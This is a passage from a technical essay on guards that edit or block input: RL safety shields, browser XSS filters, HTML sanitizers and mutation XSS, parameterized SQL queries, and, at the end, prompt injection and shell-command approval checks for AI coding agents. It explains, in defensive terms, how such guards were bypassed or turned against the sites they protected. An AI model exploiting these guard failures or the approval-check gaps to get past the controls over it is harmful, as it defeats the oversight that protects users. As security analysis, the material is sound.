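On the quadrotor, the penalty removed about three quarters of the interventions. The return also improved, although results varied widely between runs. The pendulum's controller already rarely triggered the guard, so the penalty had almost nothing to correct, and the return became much worse. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lay between the robot and its goal, so the best route ran close to the unsafe region. There the heavy penalty lowered the return without reducing the interventions.

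Another option is to train the controller on the action that ran. Krasowski and colleagues found that this helped with projection but made replacement worse, possibly because the replacement action is often one the controller would hardly ever have chosen. The problem was most visible with PPO, an algorithm that assumes its training data come from its own current behaviour.

Aliasing becomes dangerous if someone removes the guard. Gadipudi and colleagues trained a team of three simulated robots behind a projecting guard, then tested them without it among four obstacles. The robots reached all their goals but collided in 98.3% of the test runs. The guard had hidden the consequences of unsafe proposals and kept the robots out of near-collisions, so they had no experience of getting out of them.

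Training the controller only on executed actions reduced collisions to 8.0% of runs. Gadipudi and colleagues then also trained it to imitate the guard in artificial near-collisions, and the robots had no collisions in 300 test runs. In a larger team of sixteen robots, this controller collided in 7% of runs, while the one trained only on executed actions collided in every run.

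## Browser filters that edited web pages, 2008 to 2019

Web browsers have tried both rewriting and blocking pages that contain suspicious code. In 2008 Microsoft built a filter for Internet Explorer 8 that altered the suspicious code in a page and displayed the rest. Google's Chrome at first removed suspicious scripts, later blocked the whole page, and then went back to removing scripts. Both companies eventually removed their filters.

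### Cross-site scripting

A web page can contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs. A script in a bank's page runs with the bank's privileges, so it can read the customer's balance and act on the customer's behalf. In a cross-site scripting (XSS) attack, the attacker's code runs as part of a trusted site. Bates, Barth and Jackson (2010), in *Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters*, point out that such code could transfer money out of an account by imitating the customer's clicks and typing.

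Browser filters looked for reflected XSS. Many sites repeat part of a visitor's request in the page they send back, as when a search page displays the search terms. If the site copies those terms carelessly, an attacker can create a link to the site with code in place of the terms. When someone follows the link, the site copies the code into its page and the browser runs it. The link leads to the site's real address, so it rarely arouses suspicion. The Register's *Microsoft preps fix for IE 8 flaw that makes safe sites unsafe* (2010) mentions administrators at the Apache Foundation who followed such links and exposed their login details.

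A browser can look for this attack because it has both the request and the page that comes back. If the same code appears in both, the site has probably copied it from the request. But the browser can't see what happened on the server, and the page may have contained that code all along. Comparing the two texts only approximates the flow of data through the server, as Lekies, Stock and Johns note in *A tale of the weaknesses of current client-side XSS filtering*. The comparison also misses stored XSS, in which a site saves the attacker's code and sends it to later visitors, because those visitors' requests need not contain the code.

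### Why Microsoft chose to edit

David Ross, who created Microsoft's filter, explained its design in August 2008 in the Microsoft Security Response Center's *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture / Implementation*. The filter had to leave harmless pages almost undisturbed, hold up when attackers varied their attacks, and run fast. Ross rejected several options because they would disrupt ordinary browsing. Changing the request before it left the browser could leave corrupted data on the site's server. Prompting users would mean asking them questions they couldn't answer. He also called blocking entire pages "not acceptable".

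The filter ran when a user moved from one site to another. It searched the request for patterns typical of an attack. For each match it built a signature, a looser pattern that allowed for small changes the site might make when copying the text. Wherever a signature matched text in the page, the filter replaced one or more characters with a hash sign. This was meant to stop the browser from running the code. The user saw the rest of the page as usual, with a notice that the browser had modified it.

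Editing makes sense if the main worry is an accidental false positive. A filter that wrongly blocks a page takes away the whole page, while one that wrongly edits it may disable only a single script. Internet Explorer's filter also covered a good share of real flaws. *XSS Trends and Internet Explorer*, by Ross, reported that it applied to 37% of all valid vulnerabilities Microsoft learned of in the first half of 2012, though this figure doesn't measure how many attacks the filter stopped.

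Ross knew that a badly chosen edit could make a page less secure. If the filter replaced quotation marks, for instance, an attacker could deliberately trigger a replacement to enable an attack that would otherwise have failed.

### How the edits made safe sites unsafe

HTML, the language of web pages, uses punctuation to separate text for the reader from instructions for the browser. A careful site can include a visitor's words safely by enclosing them in quotation marks and encoding any quotation marks they contain. The browser then treats everything up to the closing mark as data. If a filter changes the closing mark, the data runs on to the next quotation mark in the page. From there the browser may confuse data with instructions, and may treat words that an attacker supplied as instructions.

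Microsoft's filter avoided replacing quotation marks, but another of its edits had a similar effect. Ross explains in Microsoft's *Creating XSS* that the edit let an attacker's text run as code even though the site had correctly enclosed it in quotation marks. The official description of the flaw, in Vulners' *CVE-2009-4074*, refers to attacks on sites with "no inherent XSS vulnerabilities". A browser without a filter would have displayed those pages safely. In the terms of monitor theory, the filter wasn't transparent, because it changed the meaning of pages that were already acceptable.

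The underlying mistake was to edit the page's text before the browser parsed it. The filter searched the text for patterns without building the page's structure, so it couldn't check how its edit affected the rest of the page. Changing a single character could alter how the browser read everything after it, whereas the payment guard in the earlier example misread only one number.

David Lindsay and Eduardo Vela Nava discovered the flaw, and The Register reported it in November 2009. By then, Google was sending its pages with an instruction that switched the filter off. Willison, a web developer, thought that switching it off until Microsoft released a fix was "probably a good idea". Microsoft changed the filter in January 2010 and again in March.

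In April, Lindsay and Vela Nava presented their work at the Black Hat security conference in Barcelona. According to The Register, they showed that the filter still endangered visitors to Google, Wikipedia, Twitter and Microsoft's Bing. But Ross replied that in January Microsoft had fixed the flaw known to affect prominent sites, and that real examples of the remaining flaw were "hard to come by". Microsoft scheduled a third change for June.

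Ross argued in *Guidance on Internet Explorer XSS Filter* that the filter's protection outweighed its risk "in most cases". That may have been true for users, who visit many carelessly written sites. But for a site with no XSS flaws, the filter could only add risk. Bates and colleagues report that Google, YouTube and Blogger switched it off and relied on their own defences.

Microsoft also added blocking as an option. *Controlling the XSS Filter*, by Lawrence, describes a setting from March 2010 that let a site tell the browser to withhold the whole page and show only a hash sign if the filter found a match. Microsoft could also switch a single pattern to blocking if its edits had proved unsafe, which Ross called using "a larger hammer".

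### Provoked false positives

An attacker could also use the filter to disable a chosen piece of a site's own code, without injecting anything or changing how the browser parsed the rest of the page. The attacker copied that code into a link to the site. When someone followed the link, the filter found the same code in the request and the page, treated it as a reflected attack, and disabled it.

Bates and colleagues distinguish these provoked false positives from accidental ones, which are a nuisance but rarely create a security hole. An attacker will target code that protects the site. Facebook, for example, displayed small programs by outside developers and used style rules to confine each one to a box. Bates and colleagues showed that a hostile program could get the filter to disable those rules, then cover the screen with a convincing fake login page at Facebook's own address. An attacker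 could also get the filter to disable a script that other sites used to stop outsiders from embedding their pages and tricking visitors into clicking hidden buttons.

As with disagreements between parsers, a low rate of false positives in ordinary use does not protect against an attacker, who can trigger one every time.

### Inspecting the page after parsing

Bates and colleagues traced the failures to the filter's position in the browser. A filter that reads a page's raw text has to predict how the browser will parse it, and predicting accurately is slow. The Firefox filter noXSS contained a whole parser for scripts and made pages take 14% longer to load. Its predictions still couldn't be exact, because a page's scripts can add text while the browser is parsing.

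Microsoft's filter used quick text patterns, which flagged some code that the browser would have displayed but not run, such as an example inside a text box. To limit false positives, the filter ignored requests that came from the same site. An attacker could bypass the filter by injecting an ordinary link into the page and waiting for the visitor to click it.

Bates and colleagues built XSSAuditor, which sits between the browser's HTML parser and the engine that runs scripts. By that point the browser has identified the page's scripts. The filter compares each script with the request and, if it finds a match, does not pass the script to the engine. It does not change the page's text, so the rest of the page keeps its intended structure. Unlike the payment guard, XSSAuditor needs no canonical form, because it uses the browser's own parsing.

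Chrome adopted the filter in version 4 in 2010. Lekies and colleagues later described a version that replaced suspicious values with harmless ones, such as empty text. This is replacement in the sense used for machine control. It doesn't disturb parsing because the filter changes a structure the browser has already built.

To estimate how many real flaws the design covered, Bates and colleagues took 330 random entries from a public list of XSS vulnerabilities. They discarded 76 that no longer responded, 87 that the sites had fixed and 22 that weren't XSS. They classed 96.5% of the remaining 145 as in scope, meaning the filter was designed to stop every way of injecting a script through that flaw. In the other 3.5%, the site put the attacker's text inside one of its own scripts, where the filter couldn't separate it from the site's code.

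This was a judgement about the design, not a count of blocked attacks. Bates and colleagues expected other researchers to keep finding coding errors that let attacks through. They also acknowledged that the list favoured flaws that automated scanners find easily and that sites hadn't fixed. It happened to contain no stored XSS, which the filter doesn't address.

How well Chrome's filter, XSSAuditor, worked depended heavily on the kind of flaw. Lekies and colleagues tested it on 1,602 flaws of another kind, which arise when a page's own scripts handle outside text carelessly, and got past it in 75% of cases. XSSAuditor wasn't mainly designed for such flaws, so this result doesn't contradict the 96.5%, but it does show that the figure is a poor guide to XSS as a whole.

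The filter caused no measurable slowdown. To look for false positives, Bates and colleagues released it to users of test versions of the browsers and waited for bug reports. An early version broke Facebook's chat, which loaded a script from an address given in the request. This was safe because Facebook checked the address first, but the filter couldn't detect that check. The researchers fixed the problem by narrowing the filter's scope. Bug reports can reveal such failures but don't show how often they occur.

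Even after the filter was moved, outsiders could provoke a false positive and disable a script of their choice by copying it into a link. They could no longer change how the browser parsed a page, and they couldn't disable Facebook's style rules, because the filter never touched those. Bates and colleagues accepted that scripts that stop outsiders from embedding a page could be disabled, since attackers already had other ways around many of them. They also let sites ask for the whole page to be blocked.

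### From removing scripts to blocking pages

Chrome removed only the matching script by default until West (2016), a Chrome engineer, proposed in *Intent to Ship* that it block the whole page. West called removal "in some ways the worst of all possible worlds" because it let an attacker disable chosen scripts on a site. Blocking would break some pages completely, but West argued that those pages were already partly broken, and that a visible failure would prompt their developers to fix them.

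Microsoft had ruled out blocking in 2008 because of the disruption, but Chrome's engineers now had figures on how often their filter acted. In one week, it removed scripts 2,617 times in a test version of Chrome, or on about three page views per million. A newer way of counting gave seven per million. These figures don't separate attacks from false positives, and people who install test versions may not browse like everyone else. Still, they give a rough upper limit on how many more pages blocking would break.

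Many sites had already chosen blocking. A participant in the same discussion had scanned the million most popular websites and found about 57,000 that gave the browser an instruction about the filter. About 93% of these set the filter to block, and 3% switched it off. Artur Janc of Google said the company had requested blocking for almost all its applications for years, and that Internet Explorer's edits had created XSS flaws in a few places where Google had forgotten to.

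The change took effect in Chrome 57. West expected it to cause no new problems for developers, but blocking turned out to have its own weakness.

### What a blocked page revealed

Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another site's pages. If a user is logged in to a shop, for instance, another site can open the shop's page in the user's browser but can't read the name or account number on it.

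Blocking a page could let an outside site learn text it had no permission to read. The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor* explains that the site could put a guess about the page's code into the request and then watch whether the page loaded. If the filter blocked the page, the guess was right, and the site could work out more of the text by repeating this with different guesses. The method worked only on certain pages, and it required some outward sign that the browser had blocked the page. PortSwigger's *Abusing Chrome's XSS auditor to steal tokens* demonstrated such a leak, and Chrome's developers patched it, but other signs of blocking remained.

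The leak and the provoked false positive both occur because the filter can't determine whether a site copied a script from the request or already had it in the page. Lawrence's *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018) notes that even the best filters can therefore expose information on sites with no XSS flaws. Microsoft had by then removed the filter from Edge, the successor to Internet Explorer. A faulty update had made the filter check navigation within a site and skip navigation between sites, which led to many bug reports. While dealing with them, the engineers concluded that the filter's drawbacks had long outweighed its benefits.

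### Back to removal, and then no filter

In Chrome 74, released in April 2019, Google went back to removing suspicious scripts by default instead of blocking the whole page. The Daily Swig's *Researcher demonstrates how filter-by-default can introduce further problems for user security* links the decision to new research on leaks from blocked pages. ZDNet's *Google to remove Chrome's built-in XSS protection (XSS Auditor)* attributes it to false positives that kept people out of legitimate sites. Both problems existed, and either would have been a reason to stop blocking.

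An old weakness returned when Chrome's filter went back to removing suspicious scripts by default. A researcher known as terjanq found a test site whose protective script depended on a second script. Terjanq could make Chrome's filter remove the second script, so the protection failed and terjanq's own code ran. Terjanq thought removal was more dangerous than blocking and hadn't stopped all the leaks either. In May 2019, Braun argued in *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack* that Chrome should drop the filter altogether.

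Google announced in July that it would remove the filter from Chrome. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, Sepez (2019) gave five reasons. Attackers had many ways past the filter, it broke some legitimate sites, it leaked information between sites, and the leaks were hard to fix. The fifth reason was "Once detected, there's nothing good to do." West approved the removal, citing the leaks, and Chrome 78 shipped without the filter. Firefox had never included one.

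### Was there really nothing good to do?

In the discussion after Sepez's announcement, Eric Lawrence listed three reasons why the same code might appear in both a request and a page. The best response depends on which reason applies.

| Why the code appears in both | If the browser removes the script | If the browser blocks the page |
|---|---|---|
| The site copied an attacker's code | The attack fails and the rest of the page still works | The attack fails, but the visitor loses the page |
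| Coincidence | Part of the page may stop working | The visitor loses the page for no benefit |
| An outsider copied or guessed the site's own code | The outsider disables a script of their choice | The outsider may learn what the page contains |

Removing the script and blocking the page both stop a real attack, but removal lets the visitor keep using the page. Sepez's remark holds because the filter couldn't distinguish a real attack from the other two cases. If it could have identified which scripts came from the request, it would have left the site's own script alone even when the request contained a copy of it. An outsider then couldn't have disabled that script or used the filter to test a guess about it.

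The remark therefore applies to a guard that has to guess, when an attacker can influence the guess and gain from the response. It doesn't apply to a cap on payments, for example, because the guard doesn't have to guess where the request came from. If the guard and the tool read the amount the same way, refusing a payment above the cap is a good response whoever asked for it.

Lawrence recommends Content Security Policy, which lets a website specify which scripts the browser may run. The browser can then refuse any other script without comparing the page with the request. Sanitizers that websites run themselves don't need this comparison either, because the site knows which text came from its visitors.

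Even a guard that makes no mistakes can leak information through its refusals. Suppose a company's agent answers emails from the public, and its guard blocks any reply containing a name on a confidential client list. The guard only looks names up, so it makes no errors, but someone who can get the agent to mention a name and can see whether a reply arrives can find out whether that name is on the list. Deleting the name and sending the rest of the reply would reveal the same thing to anyone who noticed the gap.

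## HTML sanitizers and the browser that reads after them

Forums, webmail services and comment sections accept formatted text, such as bold words, links and tables. The formatting arrives as HTML, which can also carry scripts, so an unchecked comment could run an attacker's code in every reader's browser. Unlike a browser filter, a website can distinguish its visitors' text from its own. It can clean the visitors' text with a sanitizer, a program that removes or changes dangerous parts of its input and passes on the rest.

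### Why sites clean comments instead of refusing them

A site that needs no formatting in visitors' text can encode all of it, replacing each character that has a special meaning in HTML with a code for displaying that character. A less-than sign normally opens a tag, but an encoded one just appears on the screen. Klein and Johns (2024), in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, call this the safe way to keep visitors' text from affecting a site's markup. Like the payment guard's whole cents, encoded text is a rewrite that leaves little room for a second interpretation. But encoding also changes harmless tags, so readers would see the tag for emphasis instead of emphasised words, as Jack J notes in *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API*.

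A site could also refuse any comment that contains forbidden HTML. The commenter would often not know what to fix, because a text editor or another program produced the HTML. If the site removes the forbidden part instead, the comment can appear at once.

Klein's slides on the same research, *Parse Me Baby One More Time*, define a sanitizer as a function that takes any input and returns a safe value resembling it. In the theory of monitors, the requirement that the output be safe is close to soundness, and the requirement that it resemble the input is close to transparency.

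### Parse, remove, serialize, parse

Most sanitizers that use a real HTML parser work in the same order, and the browser adds a fourth step:

1. The sanitizer parses the comment into a tree, in which each element, such as a paragraph or an image, sits inside the element that contains it.
2. It goes through the tree and removes whatever its rules forbid, often by comparing each element with a list of allowed ones.
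3. It serializes the cleaned tree into text.
4. The reader's browser parses that text into a tree of its own and displays the result.

Suppose a comment contains a bold word and an image that runs a script when the image fails to load. The sanitizer deletes the image or its script, keeps the bold word, and adds any closing tags the writer forgot.

The sanitizer parses a comment x into a tree G(x), applies a removal step C, and serializes the result with S. The browser then parses that output with T. The sanitizer has checked the tree C(G(x)), but the reader sees T(S(C(G(x)))). These are certain to match only if T(S(v)) = v for every cleaned tree v that the sanitizer can produce.

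The payment guard had to meet the same condition, and could do so by sending only whole cents. The condition is much harder to meet for HTML, because the number of possible trees is unlimited and T depends on the browser and on where in the page the text goes.

When the condition fails, the browser parses the cleaned text into a different tree from the sanitizer's. The new tree may contain a script that the sanitizer treated as plain text. Security researchers call this problem mutation XSS.

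### Why the second parse can differ

Browsers repair malformed HTML instead of rejecting it. Hantke and Stock (2022), in *HTML Violations and Where to Find Them*, trace this to the mid-1990s, when browser makers were competing fiercely for users. A user who saw a broken page was likely to blame the browser and switch, so the makers developed elaborate ways to fix bad pages. The HTML standard now prescribes many of these repairs. For example, if a block of text appears where a table doesn't allow it, the browser moves the text in front of the table. The standard also allows a parser to stop at an error, but Klein and Johns note that no parser does so. If a sanitizer doesn't reproduce every repair, the page it checks can differ from the one the browser displays.

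A sanitizer can fail even when it uses the browser's own parser. DOMPurify, a widely used sanitizer, can run inside the browser and use its parser, but Hantke and Stock describe a flaw that still arose in older versions. The first parse moved some elements out of a table, and the serialized text recorded them in their new positions. Different rules applied there on the second parse, so the same parser built a different tree from the comment, and harmless text became active markup.

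Where HTML is inserted matters because its meaning depends on context. A table cell, for example, makes sense only inside a table. Pages can also contain mathematical formulas and vector drawings, written in related languages with their own rules. The same tag may mean something different in a drawing than in HTML, and some HTML tags end the drawing when they appear inside it. Klein and Johns found that none of the sanitizers they tested handled all of these changes of context correctly.

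Another element, `<noscript>`, holds fallback content for browsers that don't run scripts. Browsers parse its contents as text when scripts are enabled and as markup when they are disabled. Many sanitizers parse it as if scripts were disabled, although script attacks threaten only browsers with scripts enabled. This mistake accounted for four of the bypasses in the study.

Browsers also interpret the same HTML differently. When the researchers inserted test fragments into an existing page, about 669,000 ran code in Chromium (the open-source project behind Chrome), almost exactly as many did in WebKit (Safari's engine), and only about 498,000 did in Firefox. Firefox departed from the standard in how it handled drawings and formulas. This didn't make it safer against every attack, because one fragment that Chrome treated as text got past a sanitizer and ran code in Firefox. A workaround for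 Firefox would degrade the sanitizer's output for every other browser. A sanitizer on a server also can't tailor its output to each browser, because it has no information about which one will display it.

### A test of eleven sanitizers

Klein and Johns built a program that generates hard-to-parse HTML. It started from short pieces of HTML that would run code and surrounded them at random with structures that have awkward parsing rules. They ran 12 million of these fragments through 11 sanitizers written in five programming languages. They tested each sanitizer in its default settings and, if its design allowed, in permissive settings that accepted every tag in the test. They then loaded the outputs that still contained the code into three browsers to see whether it ran.

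They also compared the sanitizers' trees with the browsers' trees. For each tree, they listed the path to every leaf, meaning an element or piece of text with nothing inside it. If two trees have n₁ and n₂ paths and share c of them, their similarity is

c / (n₁ + n₂ − c).

Identical trees score 100%. Two trees that have four leaves each and share three of them score 3/5, or 60%. According to Klein, the average similarity between the sanitizers and the browsers was below 60%. The fragments were deliberately awkward, so sanitizers probably parse ordinary comments much more accurately.

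The researchers got past nine of the 11 sanitizers, six in their default settings and three only in the permissive ones. Few sites would allow as much as the permissive settings did, but most of the bypasses needed only one or two extra tags. The study lists 16 separate bypasses for seven of the sanitizers but doesn't itemise those for the other two, which share code from an abandoned Google project.

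The table gives each sanitizer's similarity to Chrome and the number of fragments, out of 12 million, that ran code after cleaning.

| Sanitizer | Similarity to Chrome | Ran code, default settings | Ran code, permissive settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| rgrove/sanitize | 0.94 | 0 | 2,178 |
| HtmlSanitizer | 0.90 | 0 | 966 |
| DOMPurify with an older parser | 0.88 | 31 | 154 |
| AntiSamy | 0.58 | 7 | 2,116 |
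| Typo3 html-sanitizer | 0.52 | 4,754 | 52,214 |
| JSoup | 0.51 | 0 | 13,265 |
| google-caja-sanitizer | 0.50 | 5,354 | not tested |
| sanitize-html | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| sanitizer | 0.36 | 4,971 | not tested |
| loofah | 0.22 | 0 | not tested |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer | 0.15 | 5,080 | 34,384 |

The counts are a poor guide to how dangerous each sanitizer is, since an attacker needs only one working fragment. But they show that accurate parsing was not enough. The most accurate sanitizer, rgrove/sanitize, failed in its permissive settings, while the two that the researchers never got past, sanitize-html and loofah, parsed the fragments quite badly.

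Those two differed from the others in how they serialized. They always encoded the text in their output and never removed encoding that was already there. If such a sanitizer wrongly parses a script as plain text, it writes the script out in encoded form, and the browser displays the characters instead of running them. Klein and Johns calculate that consistent encoding of text and attribute values (the settings inside a tag) would have stopped 14 of the 16 listed bypasses. A serializer that encodes consistently can therefore protect readers from many of the parser's mistakes. The evidence is weaker for loofah than for sanitize-html, because loofah's settings couldn't be loosened for the second test.

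Bad parsing also damages harmless input, and encoding doesn't prevent this. All 11 sanitizers removed or altered content they should have left alone. Some of this damage came from cautious design. For instance, when a comment contains a text box, sanitize-html deletes the text inside the box, while DOMPurify encodes the text and keeps it. Both methods stop an attack, but sanitize-html's also deletes harmless text.

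Klein and Johns conclude that a sanitizer on a server cannot be both accurate and secure, because it doesn't know which browser will parse its output or where in the page the output will go. Their conclusion applies to sanitizers that try to remove only the dangerous parts of any HTML. A site that allows little more than bold and italics gives up much of that accuracy but has far fewer parsing rules to get right.

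One bypass can affect far more than a single page. Klein found a similar flaw in HotCRP, software that academic conferences use to review papers. Conferences on its hosted site share login data, so someone who set up a fake conference there could have captured a visitor's password and seen everything that person could access at the other conferences.

### Harmless text that became harmful

Of the 12 million fragments, 855,290 ran code in a browser without any cleaning. Another 19,843 ran code only after a sanitizer had processed them. That is about one in 560 of the initially harmless fragments, across all sanitizers and settings combined.

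In one case that Klein and Johns describe, the fragment contained an encoded script, which a browser would have displayed but not run. The sanitizer's parser decoded it, correctly treated it as text, and found nothing to remove. But the serializer didn't encode it again, so the browser received a working script. The site would have been safe if it had either refused the comment or published it unchanged.

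Blocking cannot cause this kind of harm, because it never produces new text. The harm is also unlikely to happen by accident. Every test fragment contained code that someone would have to plant, so the one in 560 is weak evidence about ordinary comments. An attacker may benefit from the fragment being harmless at first. Klein points out that a sanitizer can help an attack get past other security measures, and a filter that inspected the comment before it was cleaned would have found no active code.

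The fault in this case was in jsdom, a separate parsing library that DOMPurify can use on servers. A newer version had already fixed it, but updating DOMPurify did not update jsdom. Klein and Johns found the vulnerable combination in projects from Mozilla and Grafana Labs, which have since fixed it.

As with the payment guard, refusing instead of rewriting would not have prevented every bypass, because a script that the parser misreads as plain text would still get through. The study didn't test a guard that only allows or refuses, so it doesn't show how many of the 16 routes would still have worked against one.

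### Would refusing malformed HTML be practical?

Many mutations depend on browsers repairing bad HTML, so one remedy would be for browsers to stop repairing it. Hantke and Stock measured how much of the web this would break. They searched archived pages from nearly 24,000 popular domains for errors that known attacks exploit, using one snapshot a year from 2015 to 2022 and up to 100 pages per domain in each snapshot.

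In 2015, 74% of the domains had at least one such error, and in 2022, 68% still did. At that pace the errors would take about 80 years to disappear. A domain counted even if only one of its pages had an error, so the share of broken pages may be much lower. Still, a browser that refused all of these errors would fail on at least one page of about two thirds of popular sites. Hantke and Stock accept that this is too many sites for browsers to tighten their parsing all at once.

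Hantke and Stock propose doing it gradually, because some errors are far rarer than others. The two most common, a missing space between attributes and a repeated attribute, each appeared on at least 75% of the domains at some point in the eight years. Broken tables, which several mutation attacks use, appeared on 40%. One error involving mathematical formulas appeared on only three domains, so browsers could refuse it with hardly any disruption. They also estimate that automatic tools could quickly correct up to 46% of the violations.

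Chrome has taken a small step of this kind. Since 2017 it has refused to load a resource if its address contains both a line break and a less-than sign. The combination is a strong sign that an attacker has left markup unclosed so that it captures part of the page.

These figures describe whole pages, so they don't show whether an individual site could refuse malformed comments. A forum whose own editor generates the HTML could reject anything the editor would never produce. A webmail service has less freedom, because its messages come from many programs it doesn't control.

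Strict server checks can also miss the danger. *mXSS Attacks*, the paper by Heiderich and colleagues that popularised these mutations, points out that its attack texts are harmless when they reach the browser. Server filters strict enough to catch them would break many web applications.

### Parsing once with setHTML()

Browser makers have instead removed the second parse with the Sanitizer API, a set of built-in browser functions that a page's own scripts can use to clean HTML. Braun, the Mozilla engineer who argued in 2019 that Chrome should drop its XSS filter, helped design it.

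Braun's *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* explains that the first design, like existing sanitizers, took text and returned cleaned text for the page to insert. The browser therefore parsed the comment twice, first without knowing where it would go and then by the rules for its actual position. Braun considered having developers tell the sanitizer the position in advance, but nothing ensures that the page will insert the returned text there.

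In the design that browsers adopted, a script calls setHTML() on the element that will hold the comment. The browser parses the comment by the rules for that element, removes forbidden parts from the resulting tree, and places the tree directly in the page. The method returns nothing, so there is no serialized text to mutate. The reader sees the tree that the sanitizer checked, or C(T(x)) in the earlier notation. Differences between browsers matter much less because each reader's own browser does the cleaning.

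With setHTML(), the site also specifies which text is untrusted, so outsiders can't get the site's own scripts removed, as they could with Chrome's old filter.

Firefox 148, released on 24 February 2026, was the first browser to include the standardised API (Web Platform DX, *Sanitizer API*). Google had released an earlier version and then withdrawn it, according to its notice of intent to ship the new one. Chrome for Developers (2026) announced the new version on 10 March as part of Chrome 146, and Microsoft Edge has supported it since version 146. The developers of Safari's engine have expressed support for the proposal, but Jack J's compatibility table lists Safari as not supporting the API. Jack J suggests DOMPurify as a fallback for browsers without the API, so some readers still depend on a sanitizer that returns text.

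### What the site still has to decide

By default, setHTML() removes more than scripts. In an example from Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*, the method keeps a heading but deletes the image inside it, along with the image's code. A site can supply its own list of elements and attributes to keep or remove.

According to MDN's *Element*, a reference page for web developers, setHTML() always removes scripts, embedded frames and objects, and attributes that run code, even if the site's settings allow them. Three of the 11 sanitizers in the study failed only when their settings allowed too much, and this limit protects sites from that mistake.

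The guarantee covers code that runs, but a comment can mislead readers without running any code. The site still has to decide whether visitors may add links, images, or styles that change how the page looks.

Developers also have to use the right function. Browsers offer similar functions with "Unsafe" in their names, and Web Platform DX's *Unsanitized HTML parsing methods* warns against ever giving them HTML from users, because they don't clean it. Developers can also still insert HTML the older way, by assigning text to the innerHTML property, which can bring back the second parse even on a site that uses setHTML(). Jack J explains that a script can read the cleaned content back out through innerHTML as text. If the script then inserts that text elsewhere, the browser parses it again, possibly under different rules.

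A site can guard against such mistakes with Trusted Types, a browser feature that controls how scripts insert HTML. Mozilla notes that a strict policy can permit setHTML() and block the unsafe methods. Its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) reports that the company is exploring a way to combine Trusted Types with setHTML() so that sites get the protection without changing their code.

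None of this helps when a server cleans a comment and builds the page itself, because the server can send only text and the browser must parse it. A sanitizer on a server can also fall behind changes in HTML, because someone has to install its updates, whereas browsers update themselves. Klein and Johns recommend that such sites add a strict Content Security Policy, so that the browser can refuse to run an attacker's script that survives the cleaning.

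## Running the command that was checked

A guard that also runs the action can avoid the second parse that occurs when a server sends cleaned HTML to a browser. The guard turns the request into a structure, checks the structure and executes it directly, much as setHTML() displays the same tree that it checked. Databases have offered a version of this for decades, and a 2026 design called ShellPlan applies the idea to commands from AI agents.

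### Database queries with separate values

Most databases accept queries in a language called SQL. Suppose a bank's website looks up an account balance by the customer's name. A carelessly written program pastes the name the visitor typed into the text of the query. The database parses the whole text at once, so it can't separate the developer's words from the visitor's. In an SQL injection attack, someone types text that the database treats as part of the command. According to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attackers can use this to steal, alter or delete data.

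One remedy is escaping, which marks quotation marks and other special characters so that the database treats them as ordinary text. Like an HTML sanitizer, the program that does this rewrites the text and has to predict how another parser will interpret the result.

Even escaping functions written by a database's own developers can give wrong results. *Command Execution Functions*, part of the manual for the widely used PostgreSQL database, explains that correct escaping can depend on the connection's character encoding, the scheme that represents letters as bytes. An older escaping function cannot look up a particular connection's encoding, so it may give wrong results in a program that uses several connections. If the newer function finds invalid encoding, it reports an error but still produces output, which the server should reject, according to the manual.

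PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) describes a flaw in its escaping functions, which failed to neutralise quotation marks in text with invalid encoding. An attacker could exploit this if a program passed the escaped text to PostgreSQL's interactive terminal, a separate program that also accepts SQL. PostgreSQL fixed the functions in February 2025.

A parameterized query avoids escaping altogether. The developer writes the query with a placeholder where the name belongs, and the program sends the name separately. PostgreSQL handles such a query in three steps:

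1. A Parse message carries the text of the query, with its placeholders, and the server parses it.
2. A Bind message supplies a value for each placeholder.
3. An Execute message runs the query.

The query's structure is fixed before the name arrives. If the name contains SQL commands, the database looks for a customer whose name matches that text instead of running the commands. The Parse message also can't contain more than one SQL statement, which gives some extra protection.

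The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, recommends parameterized queries and strongly discourages escaping. CISA and the FBI likewise call input sanitization "brittle" and say attackers can often bypass it. The MySQL database introduced parameterized queries in 2004. Twenty years later, the agencies were responding to an SQL injection campaign that had affected thousands of organisations because developers still shipped software that mixed queries with users' text.

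Placeholders can stand only for values. The name of a table or column is part of the query's structure, so the developer needs another way to let visitors choose one. OWASP recommends matching the visitor's choice against a list of expected options, using the corresponding name from the program's own code, and rejecting anything else.

A parameterized query also doesn't determine what a value means or whether the user may use it. If a payment program sends "1.250" as a parameter, some software still has to interpret it as a number. OWASP notes that an attacker can submit another customer's legitimate value, so it also advises limiting what each database account can do.

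### Commands from an agent

Language models have no equivalent of a parameterized query. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model processes instructions and data as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. David C doubts that developers will ever prevent prompt injection as fully as SQL injection, and therefore recommends using ordinary, predictable software to limit what the system can do, even if an attacker has misled the model.

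Coding agents, which write and test software, are hard to limit in this way because they often work through a shell, a program that takes a line of text, interprets its special characters and starts other programs. The agent writes the whole shell command, so a guard has to check the command's structure as well as its values. In a database query, by contrast, a trusted developer writes the structure and an outsider supplies only the values.

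Programmers can already start a program without a shell. In Python, a command given as a list of separate arguments normally runs directly, so punctuation inside an argument has no special effect. But according to Python's documentation, Windows may still apply shell rules to the arguments of a batch file (a script of shell commands).

The same exception caused a serious flaw in the Rust programming language. Albini (2024) explains in *CVE-2024-24576* that Rust promised to pass each argument on unchanged. Windows, however, gives a new program all its arguments as a single piece of text, which the program then splits up. Most programs split the text in much the same way, but the one that runs batch files follows its own rules. Rust's escaping didn't cover all of those rules, so an attacker who controlled an argument could run other commands.

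Rust's developers couldn't find a way to escape every argument correctly, so they improved the escaping and made the library return an error for any argument it couldn't safely escape. Five months later, the Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)* (2024) reported that the fix was incomplete, because Windows ignores certain characters in file names and the library didn't. The remaining flaw needed unusual conditions, but separating the arguments had protected them only until Rust turned them back into text.

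### How ShellPlan works

In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested existing approval checks for coding agents and found that a command's effects in the shell can differ from those the check predicted. Li's alternative, ShellPlan, replaces the shell for the commands it accepts.

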